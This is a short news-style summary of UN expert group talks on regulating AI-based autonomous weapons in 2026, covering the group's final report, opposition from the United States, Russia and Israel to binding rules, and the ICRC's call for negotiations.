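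The UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on its final report on September 4, 2026. The report sets out elements for a possible instrument but does not decide its legal form, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The weapons convention requires consensus among its 128 parties, so the three countries' opposition kept a binding treaty out of November's two-year mandate.

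The expert group can still recommend a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and urged states to negotiate an instrument by acting on an October resolution that 163 states backed in a General Assembly committee. Until they do, existing humanitarian law applies, and each government decides for itself how much testing is enough.
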